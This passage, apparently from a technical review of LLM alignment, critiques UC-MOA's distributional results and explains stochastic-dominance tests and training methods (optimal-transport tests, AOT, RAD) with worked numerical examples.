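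The March version includes one attempt to measure distributions. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 responses to calculate the two measures from DPMORL for harmlessness and humour. Constraint satisfaction is the probability of meeting random requirements, and the variance objective rewards high averages and penalises spread.

| Method | Constraint satisfaction | Variance objective |
|---|---|---|
| UC-MOA | 0.718 | 0.516 |
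| Rewarded Soups | 0.674 | 0.163 |
| RiC | 0.564 | 0.066 |

These are the most relevant results in the paper, and UC-MOA leads on both. The constraint result is more informative, but UC-MOA's lead over Rewarded Soups on it is modest and comes from one pair of objectives, with no estimate of the variation between runs. The description of the thresholds seems to come directly from the DPMORL paper, since in it the thresholds depend on returns from policies "learned by DPMORL". If UC-MOA replaced DPMORL here, its own responses determined which requirements counted, which could favour it.

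The much larger lead on the variance objective is weaker evidence. That measure uses only the mean and standard deviation of each objective, so it ignores which scores occur together. For example, one model might score (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and another (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal chance. Each objective has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 under both models, so the variance objective rates them the same. But a user whose utility is the product of the scores gets an average of 0 from the first model and 0.5 from the second. The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. Its main text says that the objective encourages higher variance, while its appendix gives the standard deviations negative weights.

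Detecting rare failures requires larger samples. If one response in a thousand is seriously harmful, a sample of 2,000 responses has a 14% chance of containing none, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000. Each letter needs its own sample of this size, because a model could be safe under one letter and harmful under another.

### Tests of dominance

Testing a distributional claim properly requires many responses for each letter, with the full reward vector recorded for each response. These vectors can't be recovered from averages or from separate histograms for each objective, because neither shows which scores occurred together.

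A simple way to check for dominance is to generate two responses to each prompt and keep the first unless the second is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The resulting policy never does worse than the original on any objective, so if it ever switches, its return distribution stochastically dominates the original model's. The average gain from switching would measure how much room for improvement remains.

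Any model that samples its responses will fail this test to some extent, but the size of the gain is informative. Lee and colleagues found that, for a model trained on neither objective, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ordered 26% of response pairs the same way. If the pairs shared a prompt, the second response would beat the first on both objectives about 13% of the time. A model close to distributional Pareto-optimality should have a much lower percentage, or gain very little when it switches.

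For comparisons between different models, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, developed a statistical test based on the same order that Cai and colleagues use. It measures how close one distribution comes to dominating another. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to pair outcomes from two distributions, given a cost for each pair. Let $\mathbf{X}$ come from the model that might dominate and $\mathbf{Y}$ from its rival. The cost of a pair is

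$$c(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y})=\sum_k h(Y_k-X_k),$$

where $h$ penalises objectives on which the rival is ahead. If $h$ is zero for negative numbers and positive for positive ones, the lowest average cost is zero exactly when $\mathbf{X}$ dominates. Dividing it by the lowest cost when differences in both directions count gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1.

Take the squared shortfall as the penalty, and compare the model that scores (1, 0) or (0, 1) with the one that always scores (0.45, 0.45). In every pair, the first model is behind by 0.45 on one objective and ahead by 0.55 on the other. The violation ratio for the claim that it dominates is

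$$\frac{0.45^2}{0.45^2+0.55^2}\approx0.40.$$

The ratio for the opposite claim is about 0.60, so neither model comes close to dominating.

This gradual measure is less sensitive than strict dominance to scores that would never occur. In the earlier example of two normal distributions, with means of 10 and 0 and slightly different spreads, only such scores kept the first from dominating. Its violation ratio is practically zero, so it would count as almost dominant.

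With finite samples, optimal transport becomes less accurate as the number of objectives grows. Its error generally shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples and $d$ objectives, so halving it with three objectives takes about eight times as many samples. Rioux and colleagues add a penalty that spreads out the pairing. With this penalty, halving the error takes about four times as many samples for any number of objectives, and the calculation is faster. They also prove that resampling the data (the bootstrap) gives valid estimates of uncertainty. They intend the method for comparing language models on several metrics, so it would suit UC-MOA's letters and baselines.

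Unlike dominance, the ratio depends on the units of each reward. Suppose one model always scores (1, 0) and another always scores (0, 1). With a squared penalty, the ratio for the first dominating the second is 1/2, but doubling the scale of the first objective lowers it to 1/5. Researchers would have to fix the reward scales and the acceptable ratio in advance, because otherwise they could choose values that favour their own method.

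### Training for dominance directly

Some recent methods build stochastic dominance into the training objective itself. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, introduced Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). AOT starts from the quantity that DPO uses as an implicit reward, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In its unpaired version, it tries to make the distribution of this quantity for chosen responses dominate the distribution for rejected ones. With one number per response, the best pairing comes from sorting. If $u_{(j)}$ and $v_{(j)}$ are the $j$-th smallest values for chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

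$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}h\big(u_{(j)}-v_{(j)}\big),$$

where $h$ is now large when its input is negative.

Suppose two chosen responses have log-ratios of 0.2 and 1.0, and the rejected responses to the same prompts have 0.5 and −0.3. The first pair is in the wrong order, so DPO would push hard to correct it. After sorting, AOT compares 0.2 with −0.3 and 1.0 with 0.5, so the chosen distribution already dominates. Dominance is therefore a weaker requirement than getting every pair right. But it doesn't need pairs, so AOT can learn from separate collections of good and bad responses.

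Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, an open model, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with reference answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The unpaired version of AOT scored 31.3% and a paired version 29.9%, compared with 27.4% for DPO and 17.1% for the original model. Scores on six other benchmarks were similar across the alignment methods. These 2024 results show that a loss based on dominance can train a useful language model. However, the scores are also averages, and the dominance is between two sets of training examples under the model's own implicit reward, which gives little information about the quality distribution of the responses the model produces.

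AOT also works with a single reward. For a dataset that scored responses on several attributes, Melnyk and colleagues added up the attribute scores and split the responses at the median into chosen and rejected. This equally weighted sum discards the information about combinations that UC-MOA's utility functions are meant to use.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) applies stochastic dominance to safety. Safe RLHF usually maximises reward while keeping the expected cost, a score for harm, below a limit. The paper's method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces that limit with a constraint on the whole cost distribution. Suppose one model has a cost of 0.01 on every response, and another has a cost of 1 on one response in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Their expected costs are equal, but the second fails a dominance constraint that uses the first as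 its reference, because the second is more likely to cause serious harm.

RAD can also give some quantiles of the cost more weight than others. Chittepu and colleagues prove that any improvement under the weighted constraint also improves a corresponding class of spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles. A developer can therefore choose how much the worst responses matter. This brings RAD closer than AOT to what a cautious user of a conditioned model would want. But the dominance constraint applies only to the cost, so it doesn't control how safety and helpfulness combine in the same response.

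Extending either idea to a full reward vector would be harder. Sorting works for AOT because single numbers have a natural order, but vectors such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do not. A version for several objectives would need a general optimal transport calculation, like the one in Rioux and colleagues' test, at every training step. It would also need a different target distribution for each user, because dominance alone doesn't rank two policies that suit different people.
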